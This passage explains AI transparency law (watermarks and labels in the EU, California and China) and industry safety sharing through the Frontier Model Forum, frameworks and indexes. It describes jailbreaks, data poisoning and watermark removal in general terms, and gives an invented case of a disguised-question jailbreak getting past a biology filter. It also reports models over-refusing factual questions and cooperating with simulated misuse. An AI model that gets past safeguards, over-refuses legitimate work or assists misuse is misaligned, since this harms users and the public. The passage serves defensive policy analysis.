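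Providers must offer a free detector. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, but never journalists, researchers, authorities or civil society groups. Providers may restrict their detectors for plain text to verified experts, because the results can mislead. Providers must delete submitted content immediately after checking it. A replacement detector must still recognise older marks.

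Signatories test their marks against many changes, including compression, cropping, screenshots, paraphrasing, repeated translation, and printing and rescanning. They also have to consider attempts to remove marks or copy them onto other content. But the Code sets no maximum error rate. Garina (2026), in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*, points out that without common benchmarks, providers will at first rely on their own tests. One company could call its watermark robust after testing it against light compression, and another after testing against a determined attack, and outsiders would have trouble comparing the results.

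Someone who doesn't know which generator made a picture may not know which watermark detector to use. If a journalist ran an authentic photograph through 100 detectors, each with an independent false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 1%. By 2 February 2027, signatories must make their watermark detectors work together. They can use a common method for sending queries to the right detector, build a shared detector, add a *signpost* (an openly readable mark that indicates which detector to use), or adopt a comparable solution.

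### What deployers have to label

For deepfakes, the Code's usual method of disclosure is an icon with the letters "AI", which viewers must be able to see at first exposure without clicking anything. Audio needs a short spoken notice at the beginning or another recognisable sound. For evidently artistic or satirical works, deployers can disclose the deepfake in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

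AI-generated text does not need a label if an editor has reviewed it and takes responsibility for it. Munch (2026) notes in *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures to qualify for this exception. The exception does not cover deepfakes. A newspaper whose editor has checked an AI-written article can publish it without a label, but must label a deepfake photograph beside it.

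The person who posted the bridge picture may have no duty, because the Act does not count someone acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity as a deployer. Platforms that only distribute other people's content are not deployers either, but the Commission strongly encourages them to keep the marks. The largest platforms can use the marks to meet their duties on systemic risk under the EU's Digital Services Act. The hidden mark may be the only safeguard the AI Act requires for a deepfake that an individual makes at home.

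### Signatories and the grace period

By 18 November 2026, the European Commission (2026) had counted 266 signatories of the Code. The section for providers had 103 signatories and the section for deployers had 219, so 56 organisations had signed both. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the section for providers. Makers of marking tools can sign that section too, so the 103 signatures don't show how many generators are covered.

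Google says it is working with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, Nvidia and OpenAI to spread a common watermarking system, the French technology site Clubic reports in *Google va bientôt marquer et étiqueter tous les contenus en Europe* (2026). Google also warned that several AI labels and legal notices on the same content could confuse people. Google has a commercial interest in fewer rules, but the concern is reasonable, since a label is useful only if people notice it.

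The Omnibus, the July 2026 law that postponed the high-risk duties, also created the grace period until 2 December for generative systems already on the market. The delay covered only the marking rule, so from 2 August an existing chatbot that also generated pictures still had to tell users that it was an AI. Deployers received no extra time. For four months, an advertising agency had to label its deepfakes even if the tool that made them did not yet mark its output.

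Nobody has to retroactively mark content generated before 2 August, so the web will contain many unmarked AI pictures for years, whatever providers do now. However, AI text written before that date and published later needs a label if it falls under the rule for deployers.

### California and China

California passed its AI Transparency Act, SB 942, in 2024 and extended it to platforms and camera makers a year later with AB 853. SB 1000 rewrote much of it on 30 September 2026, with immediate effect. China's rules on labelling, from four government agencies, have applied since 1 September 2025 together with a mandatory national standard, GB 45438-2025. The two systems differ from the European one mainly in who has to tell the public:

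| | EU | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | Text, images, audio, video | Images, audio, video | Text, images, audio, video, virtual scenes |
| Hidden mark | Shows that AI made or altered the content; further details optional | Also gives the provider, system, version, time and a unique identifier | Metadata with the provider's name or code and a content number; watermark encouraged |
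| Visible label | From deployers, on deepfakes and some text | Providers no longer have to offer one | From providers, on content that could confuse the public |
| Platforms | Encouraged to keep marks | Must show certain provenance data from 2027, under AB 853 | Must check metadata and label posts |

Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) explains that SB 1000 removed the threshold of one million monthly users, so a small company with a publicly accessible image generator now has the same duties as Google. SB 1000 also dropped the requirement that providers let users add a visible label. It kept the hidden disclosure, which must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible. That qualification matters a great deal, given the attacks on watermarks.

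SB 1000 also replaced the law's "AI detection tool" with a "disclosure verification tool". The new name is more accurate, because the tool looks for the provider's own marks and can't recognise AI content in general. Providers may use a third party's tool but must still offer it free of charge.

California also deals with companies that license a generator and disable its marks. A provider that knows of this has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee, which then has 96 hours to restore compliance or stop using the system. If the licensee doesn't report doing either, the provider must report the licensee to the attorney general. But providers don't have to look for violations, so a licensee that nobody complains about may never receive a notice.

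China's standard specifies labels in much more detail. On a picture, the height of the lettering must be at least 5% of the picture's shorter side. An audio file can carry a spoken notice or the rhythm "short, long, short, short", which is Morse code for "AI". Users can ask for a file without a visible label, but the provider must first tell them of their duty to label it and must keep a record for at least six months.

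Chinese platforms have to check each upload for signs of AI generation and label what they find in one of three ways. If the metadata identifies a picture as AI-generated, the platform labels it as such. If the metadata is missing but the user declares that AI made the picture, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration but the platform finds other traces of AI, it labels the picture as suspected AI-generated content. The labels show how certain the platform is, which a simple "AI" icon does not. They also let platforms cast doubt on authentic pictures, in a country where the authorities closely control what people may publish.

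### Whether platforms keep the marks

Two tests from October 2025 found that most platforms failed to tell users when content was AI-generated. The Washington Post, in *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps. Only one told users it wasn't real* (Schaul, 2025), posted a video from OpenAI's Sora generator with its C2PA metadata intact. Only YouTube disclosed the video's origin, and viewers had to open the description to see the disclosure. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, posted 516 AI-generated items on several platforms for *Tech platforms promised to label AI content. They're not delivering*. The platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of them.

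A single video and one set of posts can't give a precise failure rate, and both tests took place before the European and Californian duties began. But they show that the platforms' voluntary promises were not enough, even when the mark was present and followed an open standard. AB 853's rule for large platforms addresses this failure directly, while the EU mostly encourages the same step rather than requiring it.

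### Whether labels change what people believe

In *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024), 4,976 people in the United States and Britain rated news headlines. An "AI-generated" label made them rate a headline as less accurate and less worth sharing, whether or not it was true and whether or not an AI had written it. A "false" label had about three times the effect. Many participants assumed that an AI had written the whole article without human help, which supports the Code's suggestion to state whether AI generated the content or only modified it.

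Labeling an argument as AI-generated may not change how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy, such as whether colleges should pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about who wrote it. The messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change this, although most participants believed them. This isn't necessarily a failure of labeling, because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it. But a government that wants to limit mass persuasion by AI can't rely on labels.

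Deepfakes are a harder case because the false picture is the evidence. Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, showed people a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. A specific warning that the video was fake reduced its influence, but many participants, including some who believed the warning, still relied on the video when they judged the person's guilt.

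Labeling some content can affect how people judge the rest. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Pennycook and colleagues found that attaching warnings to some false headlines led participants to consider the false headlines without warnings more accurate. That experiment concerned fact-checking, and AI labels may work differently. If they have the same effect, an AI-generated picture that has lost its label could become more convincing as more of the pictures around it carry labels.

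## How developers share good practice

Researchers have published their attacks on watermarks, so every developer can learn from them. But a method for getting a model to help with a biological weapon is too dangerous to publish, and the developer that discovers it may be the only one able to warn the others. Six large companies have set up a private channel for such findings. Less sensitive knowledge, such as how to organise a risk assessment, spreads through published documents.

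### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025, all six signed a voluntary agreement to share information about severe risks from frontier models. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, experts and lawyers had spent the previous year defining its scope and setting up legal protections. It covers:

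- *Vulnerabilities*: flaws that someone could exploit, such as a jailbreak, or an opening for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the training data.
- *Threats*: who is trying to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, and by what means.
- *Capabilities of concern*: abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with chemical or biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting autonomously.

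A finding that a model treats older job applicants unfairly fits none of these categories. The Forum keeps the scope narrow so that teams building defences against the worst risks get information they can act on.

Recipients may use the information only for safety and security. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses, which fall into four groups:

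- *Finding and fixing weaknesses*: vulnerability assessments, better safeguards, and safer training, for instance with artificial examples that close a known gap.
- *Watching for attacks*: threat detection, and monitoring for misuse or unauthorised access.
- *Testing and research*: model evaluations and safety research.
- *Preparation*: incident-response plans and internal safety policies.

A company could therefore use a rival's jailbreak to test its own filters, but not to write an advertisement about the rival's weak ones.

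The Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law, but it doesn't explain how in its public accounts. The limits on scope and use probably provide some of this protection. Competition authorities worry most about rivals exchanging prices, launch plans or customer lists, and none of these belongs to the three categories. A developer can also describe a jailbreak without revealing how it trained its model. Sharing information about capabilities of concern is more awkward, because a warning that a model has become much better at hacking also gives competitors information about an unreleased product.

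Safety and business motives are hard to separate. The Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that the three companies also use the Forum to share signs of *adversarial distillation*, which means training a cheaper model on another company's outputs without permission. OpenAI confirmed this, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. Such copying raises a safety concern because the copied model may lack the original's safeguards. But US officials reportedly estimate that it also costs American developers billions of dollars in annual profit, so the companies have a commercial reason to act together against cheaper competitors.

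### One weakness from discovery to repair

This example is invented, and its sequence of events is only plausible, because the Forum's public documents don't set out its procedure step by step. Two members, Alder and Birch, each sell a chatbot with a filter that blocks dangerous questions about biology.

1. Alder's testers find a way to disguise forbidden questions that gets past the filter in 40 of 100 attempts.
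2. Alder puts a temporary block on the technique and starts to retrain its filter.
3. Its safety staff confirm that the finding counts as a vulnerability under the agreement, and its lawyers remove anything about customers, training methods and future products.
4. Alder sends the other five members a description, some sample prompts and an estimate of how serious the weakness is.
5. Birch tries the prompts on its own chatbot, where they work in 25 of 100 attempts.
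6. Birch generates hundreds of similar prompts, trains its filter on them and repeats the test. The technique now works once in 100 attempts.
7. Birch checks that the filter still lets through ordinary questions from biology students, and tells the other members which change helped.

One success in 100 attempts is compatible with a true rate of about 5% by the Wilson formula, so a patient attacker might still get through. Alder also has to decide when to send its warning. Waiting until its own repair is finished leaves Birch's chatbot exposed, but sending the warning at once gives five rivals a working attack on Alder's product.

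Estimating severity in step 4 is harder than it sounds. When Anthropic published a draft scale in 2026, it noted that developers and governments had no agreed way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Forum proposed a common rating system in November. The system resembles CVSS, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. It rates a jailbreak by how much it adds to an attacker's abilities, how widely it works and how easily someone can use it. With such a scale, Birch could tell whether Alder's warning justified waking its engineers at night.

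If an outside researcher had found the weakness, it would have been less clear how to report it. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Gleave reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks. His organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for many developers before release and has personal contacts at others. Even so, it has found that companies listen but dispute the severity, set their own timetable for a fix and don't guarantee that they will act. A researcher without those contacts might warn one company and never reach the other five.

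### What the first year achieved

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, a progress update from February 2026, reports that members shared information in all three categories during the first year, including collections of jailbreaks, and used it to improve their models' security. The Forum also used the shared information to write guidance on *dual-use* prompts, which can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes, and to build datasets for testing how models respond to them. It planned to try sharing with companies outside the group, starting with other frontier developers.

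Outsiders can't check much about the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing scheme. The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page lists three public documents about it, but none states how many warnings members sent, how long the recipients took to act, or which weaknesses anyone fixed as a result. The documents also don't show whether all six companies contributed or some mostly received information.

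The Forum has good reason to keep the jailbreaks secret, but it could publish statistics without helping attackers. For example, it could report how many warnings members exchanged in a year and how long a typical recipient took to fix the weakness. The public could then see whether the scheme worked.

Indirect evidence suggests that good defences don't spread automatically to every Forum member. In tests of four leading models, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found large differences in how well their safeguards resisted attack. One of the two weaker models came from a Forum member. This doesn't prove the agreement failed, because a company can receive a warning and still choose a cheaper filter.

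### Sharing, reporting and response

The Forum separates its own activity from two others that people often confuse with it. Suppose that, before Birch repairs its filter, a criminal uses the technique to produce a toxin and injures 60 people. Three different things would then have taken place or would have to:

- *Information sharing* is the continuing, voluntary exchange of knowledge in several directions, mostly before anything has gone wrong. Alder's warning to Birch is an example.
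- *Incident reporting* is a formal notice to an authority after a defined event, usually because a law requires it. Birch would have to inform state officials within the legal deadline.
- *Incident response* is the work of limiting the damage while the event unfolds. Birch's staff would block the technique, preserve the records and help the police.

At a NIST workshop in May 2026, the Frontier Model Forum said that it plays no part in mandatory incident reporting. It worries that mandatory reporting could discourage voluntary sharing. Companies will limit what they tell each other if joining a discussion can create a duty to report.

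This might happen under New York's law, where reasonable belief that an incident has occurred can start the deadline. If Alder's message contained signs that someone had already used the technique to cause serious harm through Birch's chatbot, reading it could start Birch's deadline. Birch's lawyers might then want to check such messages before Birch receives them, and Alder's lawyers might not want to put them in writing.

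The concern is reasonable, but the Forum's members benefit from narrow duties because they are the companies that would have to report. The problem should be rare under current state laws, since a jailbreak that testers find before anyone is hurt almost never meets the definition of a critical safety incident. It would become more common if legislators extended the duties to near misses. The Forum would leave near misses to voluntary channels, where companies can analyse them without fear of a penalty, but authorities would then miss those early warnings. A legislature could ease the conflict by barring officials from basing penalties on voluntarily shared warnings, while keeping the duty to report actual harm.

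The Forum adds that an authority needs trained staff and clear procedures to act on reports. A state office that received Birch's notice on a Friday evening but did not read it until Monday would have fulfilled its legal role without helping anyone.

### What spread through published safety frameworks

Any developer can read and copy a competitor's published safety framework. METR proposed such frameworks in 2023, and the first company piloted one that September. In May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish their own under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and four more joined later. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), so at least eight of the twenty signatories had not.

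METR looked for nine elements in the twelve documents:

| Element | Frameworks with it | Missing from |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for released models | 12 | None |
| Oversight of whether staff follow the framework | 12 | None |
| Rules for updating the framework | 12 | None |
| Protection of model weights | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Cohere, Nvidia, xAI |
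| Conditions for halting a release | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Drawing out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, Nvidia, xAI |

The elements that every company adopted are relatively easy to promise. Conditions for stopping development could make a company lose its market position, and thorough testing takes expert time and can produce unwelcome results, so it is not surprising that fewer frameworks include them.

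Five of the Forum's six members had all nine elements, and Amazon lacked only one. But G42, an Emirati company outside the Forum, also had all nine, so a developer can evidently adopt the full set without taking part in the private exchange. The comparison doesn't show who learned from whom, because several companies may have followed METR's original proposal independently.

Frameworks with similar headings can also set different rules. In the versions that METR compared, a model that significantly lowered the barriers for a low-skilled person to make and use a known biological weapon would reach Microsoft's "Critical" level. At OpenAI, helping a novice create a known biological threat counted as "High", and "Critical" required something worse, such as enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A reader who compared only the labels would think that a Microsoft model was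 more dangerous than an OpenAI model with the same capability.

The frameworks have changed since. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that every Forum member now treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found fuller frameworks at five large developers but judged that they had "weak teeth", since some still lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. It also urged Anthropic to reverse changes in version 3.0 of its framework, which replaced the version in METR's comparison. Developers that copy a leading company's framework can also copy changes that weaken it.

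Frameworks have become very easy to copy. METR (2025) released an example with ready-made wording and blanks to fill in, based mainly on the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, and waived its copyright so that anyone can use it. METR warns that it does not consider the text state of the art or believe that it reduces risks to acceptable levels. A small developer could use the example to make sure it covers the important topics, but could also fill in the blanks in an afternoon without changing how it tests its models.

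Guidance also exists for *model specifications*, the documents in which developers describe how their models are meant to behave. *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026) classifies what such a document can contain, advises on writing and applying one, and lists eight open problems.

### The Hiroshima reporting framework

Safety frameworks differ in structure, so readers have to search each one for the same fact. The G7 countries chose a questionnaire instead. Their Hiroshima AI Process produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in 2023. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, launched the questionnaire for reporting on the code. The questions follow the code's 11 actions and cover subjects such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing, according to the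 OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*.

The OECD's *A milestone in international AI transparency* records that the first publication contained reports from 19 organisations. The total for the first round later reached 25, and Perset and Fialho Esposito analysed 20 of them for the OECD. Most of the reports described risk management in general terms and gave few figures. Some covered a single model and others a whole company, which made them harder to compare.

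Version 2.0, launched on 28 May 2026, has different questions for organisations that develop models, those that build applications and those that use AI in their work. For example, a hiring-software supplier no longer has to explain how it would secure the weights of a model it didn't train. Organisations can also link to entries in an OECD catalogue for the tools they use, so that readers can try the same methods.

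OECD (2026) reports that more than 50 organisations had pledged to use the new form by the launch. They include Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, the Paris transport operator RATP and a preparatory school. Anthropic, which had pledged to take part in the first round, was not on the list, and neither was Meta. Organisations can submit a report at any time and should update it every year. The OECD's next analysis will include reports submitted by 1 September 2026.

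The wider membership helps small companies learn from large ones, but a collection of reports from schools, transport companies and software firms gives readers less information about the few developers whose models pose the most severe risks. The OECD also doesn't certify the answers, and CADE's *OECD introduces reporting system for G7 Hiroshima AI code of conduct implementation* notes that a listing is not an endorsement.

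### Cross-testing and common guidance

A developer can learn more from a rival's safety tests than from the rival's answers to a questionnaire. In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models and published the results that August. Each company relaxed some of the external safeguards on its models so that the other could examine the models themselves.

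OpenAI found that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 followed developers' instructions well when users' requests conflicted with them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than OpenAI's reasoning models. In tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of questions, which reduced false answers but made the models less useful. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models overall, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to cooperate with simulated misuse.

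Cross-testing can expose blind spots, because a company tends to train its models against the failures it already tests for. But each company had designed its tests around its own models and knew how to get the best performance from those models, so the scores were a poor basis for ranking the two. The companies also chose which models to make available and what to publish. A rival has the expertise to test a frontier model, but it gains from finding faults and may also go easy in the hope of lenient treatment in return. Cross-testing therefore can't replace an independent evaluator working inside the company.

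Developers that don't have a rival willing to test their models can use guidance from the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies, universities and civil society groups. Its *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* was published in October 2023. A developer specifies how capable its model is and how it plans to release it, and receives a list of suitable practices. A company that lets anyone download a powerful model gets different advice from one that keeps it on its own servers, because released weights can't be withdrawn. The guidance is free, and nobody checks whether developers that endorse it follow it.

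### What companies gain and risk by sharing

A private exchange can break down if members *free-ride*, meaning they receive warnings without sending any. Suppose that an exchange has six companies, and that a company sending a warning loses 3 units in staff time and advantage while each of the other five gains 1 unit. If all six send one warning, each gains 5 units and loses 3, so each is 2 units better off. If one company only listens, it gains 5 and loses nothing. If two companies free-ride, the other four gain 3 each and break even. If a third joins them, the remaining three lose more than they gain and have a reason to stop sharing.

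In a group of six, members can see which companies never contribute and can respond by sharing less with them. This becomes harder as the group grows. The Forum's public accounts mention no minimum contribution.

Companies gain something from warning their rivals about risks. The rival may return the favor, and a disaster at one company could lead to strict rules for all of them. But a smaller failure that embarrasses a competitor may bring in new customers, and a company that could have prevented it loses nothing by staying silent. Sharing is therefore most likely for the severe risks that the Forum's agreement covers, and least likely for everyday failures.

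Antitrust law is a more specific obstacle. US law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and an exchange of sensitive commercial information can be evidence of such an agreement. A warning about a jailbreak is unlikely to break that law, but an agreement among developers not to release a model until it passes a certain test is riskier, because it could delay products and shut out companies that can't afford the test. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, has warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for rules that create an anti-competitive "moat".

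OpenAI has confirmed that it is working with Anthropic and Google on a new AI standards body, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The body would reportedly set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* first reported that the companies hope to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight. Their model is FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokerage firms. But FINRA answers to a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can reject its rules. Without such a supervisor, three leading developers writing rules for the rest of the industry would find it harder to show that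 the rules served safety rather than their own market share.

Many capable developers remain outside the Forum, including xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba. An attacker blocked by well-protected chatbots can switch to a less protected one, or download an open model and remove its safeguards. Other agreements include some of the missing companies, but none includes every company that would need the same warning. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists Nvidia and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, among the signatories of the White House accord of September 2026, whose members promised to meet regularly and set safety standards. Mistral and Cohere are among ten developers that promised to provide early warnings under the "Paris call for AI safety and security", according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety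 and security*. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed the Paris call.

### What aviation has that AI lacks

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no channel for warning TWA's pilots.

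The United States responded with the Aviation Safety Reporting System, through which pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew report mistakes and near misses. The space agency NASA, rather than the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), has received these reports since 1976, because people were reluctant to confess to the authority that could punish them. NASA's analysts remove identifying details, warn the FAA and the industry about urgent hazards, and put reports into a database that anyone can search. The protection does not cover accidents or crimes, and a separate agency investigates accidents.

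The Forum cites aviation as an industry to learn from, but AI lacks several of the conditions behind aviation's reporting system. One is a neutral recipient for reports. NASA, which receives them, neither runs nor fines airlines, whereas the companies that exchange warnings through the Forum are also its members.

People who report aviation safety problems also have legal protection. The FAA may not use their reports to penalise them, and someone who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty even if the FAA learns of it by other means. An engineer at an AI company has no comparable protection for reporting an ordinary near miss, since the whistleblower protection in California's SB 53 concerns much graver dangers. In 2015 Congress passed a law that shields cybersecurity companies from antitrust and other claims when they share signs of an attack. It might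 cover a jailbreak but is unlikely to cover a discovery about a model's knowledge of biological viruses. The law was also due to expire after ten years, and Congress at first extended it only for short periods.

Airlines fly the same types of aircraft through the same airspace, so one crew's report about a confusing runway approach helps other crews. AI models differ more from one another, and a fix for one filter may not work on another. A developer would need to know in detail how the other model works to judge whether a warning applied to its own, and competitors most want to keep those details secret.

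Congress could protect people who report problems with AI and create a neutral body to receive their reports, but keeping those reports anonymous would still be difficult. NASA receives roughly 100,000 aviation safety reports a year, so one without names could come from almost any crew. Readers of a similar report about a frontier model could probably guess the company, as they might with the states' annual incident summaries.

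## Scoring and auditing what developers disclose

Researchers can score how much a developer discloses by checking its public documents for a fixed list of facts. The score doesn't measure whether the disclosures are true, so a developer that invented its figures for computing power and energy use could still get full marks for disclosing them. Verifying the figures usually takes an auditor with access to the company's own records.

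### From an indicator to a score

Since 2023, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project of researchers at Stanford and other American universities, has measured how much large developers disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the third edition, which has 100 *indicators* worth one point each. Of these, 34 concern the resources that go into a model, such as data and computing power, 30 the model itself, and 36 its distribution and use.

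One indicator is about web crawling. The imaginary developer whose crawler, FinchBot, appeared in the section on training data might go through these steps:

1. *Definition*: the researchers ask for the crawler's name and the way in which website owners can opt out. They add notes on what counts as an answer and an example of a good one.
2. *Evidence*: the developer has four weeks to write a report on all 100 indicators, and can ask for two more. It names FinchBot but writes only that it "respects website owners' choices".
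3. *Scoring*: two researchers score the answer independently. One awards the point. The other refuses it, because a website owner still wouldn't know how to opt out. They discuss the case and agree on zero.
4. *Reply*: the developer sees its provisional scores and has a week to respond. It publishes instructions for opting out, and the researchers award the point.
5. *Publication*: the researchers publish the final scores together with the report.

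Only 7 of the 23 developers the researchers approached in 2025 submitted a report. For six others, the researchers searched public documents and ran an AI agent in parallel to search for the same information. For each company, the agent found information the researchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators, and missed information they had found on 8. It also returned irrelevant material, so experts still had to check its findings.

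The companies' replies raised their scores by almost 10 points on average, and AI21 Labs gained 19. A low score can therefore mean that a company keeps a lot secret or that it spent little staff time on the index.

A developer can earn a point without the public learning the fact in question. For example, a developer that rents its computers may not know how much energy they used, but it can still earn the point by saying so and naming the cloud company that has the figure.

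### The 2025 results

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69. The paper's abstract gives the new average as 40, and the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), gives it as 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

Developers revealed least about the resources that go into a model. On average, they earned 27% of the points for resources, 46% of those for the model itself, and 49% of those for distribution and use. Mistral and Midjourney earned no points for resources. The only fact about resources that a clear majority disclosed was who provided their computing power, which is easy to reveal.

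No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the questions in its tests, so readers can't rule out contamination.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five scored companies that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, all received mid-range scores. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low score but gain little from a very high one. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, mainly serve business customers, who can make documentation a condition of buying.

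### How far the comparison with 2024 holds

The 17-point fall overstates how much scores changed among companies included in both years. The researchers scored Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and these averaged only 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49, so the newcomers account for roughly half of the fall. Some companies from the 2024 edition also dropped out.

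The researchers also changed most of the indicators, keeping only 9 of the 100 the same, deriving 36 from older ones and writing 55 from scratch. They made some harder to meet. In 2024, a developer could earn a point by describing its model as capable of "text generation". In 2025, it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained the model to have. A company that published the same documents in both years could therefore have lost points.

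Participation fell as well, from 74% of the companies contacted to 30%. Mistral, which wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, lost 37 points. The figures don't show how many of those points it would have kept by taking part.

Better evidence of a real decline is that companies have stopped disclosing facts they used to publish. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024, but none of them in 2025. The scores predate SB 53 and most enforcement of the AI Act, so they can't show what either law has achieved.

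### Agreement between scorers

If two researchers often disagreed about whether an answer deserved a point, a company's score would depend on who read its report. For the 2025 edition, they made 1,300 pairs of decisions (100 indicators for each of 13 companies) and agreed on 89.4% of them before discussion. Some of that agreement would have occurred by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

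Here *p_o* is the observed share of agreement and *p_e* is the share expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose that two scorers judge the same 100 answers:

| | Scorer B awards the point | Scorer B refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer A awards the point | 30 | 6 |
| Scorer A refuses it | 4 | 60 |

They agree on 90 answers, so *p_o* is 0.90. Scorer A awards points to 36% of the answers and scorer B to 34%. If they decided independently at those rates, they would agree on 0.36 × 0.34 + 0.64 × 0.66, or about 54%, of the answers. This gives:

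κ = (0.90 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.78

The same 90% agreement can be little better than chance when points are rare. If both scorers awarded a point to one answer, both refused it to 89, and each awarded five points that the other refused, chance alone would produce 89% agreement, and kappa would be only 0.11.

The published averages allow a rough estimate of kappa for the transparency index. The average score was about 31 before the companies replied. If both scorers awarded points at that rate, chance agreement would be 57% and kappa about 0.75, which is fairly good. But this estimate covers all 13 companies together, and agreement could be much weaker for a company with very few points.

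Kappa measures only consistency, so two scorers who believe the same false statement agree perfectly. Scorers can also share a bias, particularly if they work in the same team. One of the index's lead researchers, Kevin Klyman, began working at Google in October 2025. According to the paper, the scores were final by then and a colleague independently reviewed his contributions.

### Grades from a panel of experts

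When an indicator is worth a single point, a thorough safety plan can score the same as a barely sufficient one. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, relies on expert judgement instead. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts from outside the companies graded nine developers in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. Their evidence covered 37 indicators and came from public documents up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies answered.

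Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind received a C, Meta a D+, and Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. The other three, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, failed.

The two indexes can rank the same companies differently. DeepSeek scored 32 points for transparency, more than twice xAI's 14, but ranked below xAI in the safety index. According to the safety index, DeepSeek had no published safety framework. The indexes are from different years and measure different things. A developer can reveal a good deal about how it built a model and still have no published plan for preventing severe harm.

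Reviewers using expert judgement can penalise a framework for vague thresholds, even if it covers every required topic. However, each reviewer decides how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps the individual grades confidential. An average of 2.0 (a C) could come from seven Cs or from four Bs and three grades of D−. Outsiders can't tell which, and can't calculate a kappa or any other measure of agreement between reviewers.

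The choice of indicators also reflects the institute's own views. One indicator is whether a company's leaders endorsed a 2025 statement on superintelligence that the institute organised, and another is whether the company answered the institute's survey. A reader who disagrees with the institute about superintelligence can ignore the overall grade and still use the evidence, which the institute publishes in full.

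### The five steps of an audit

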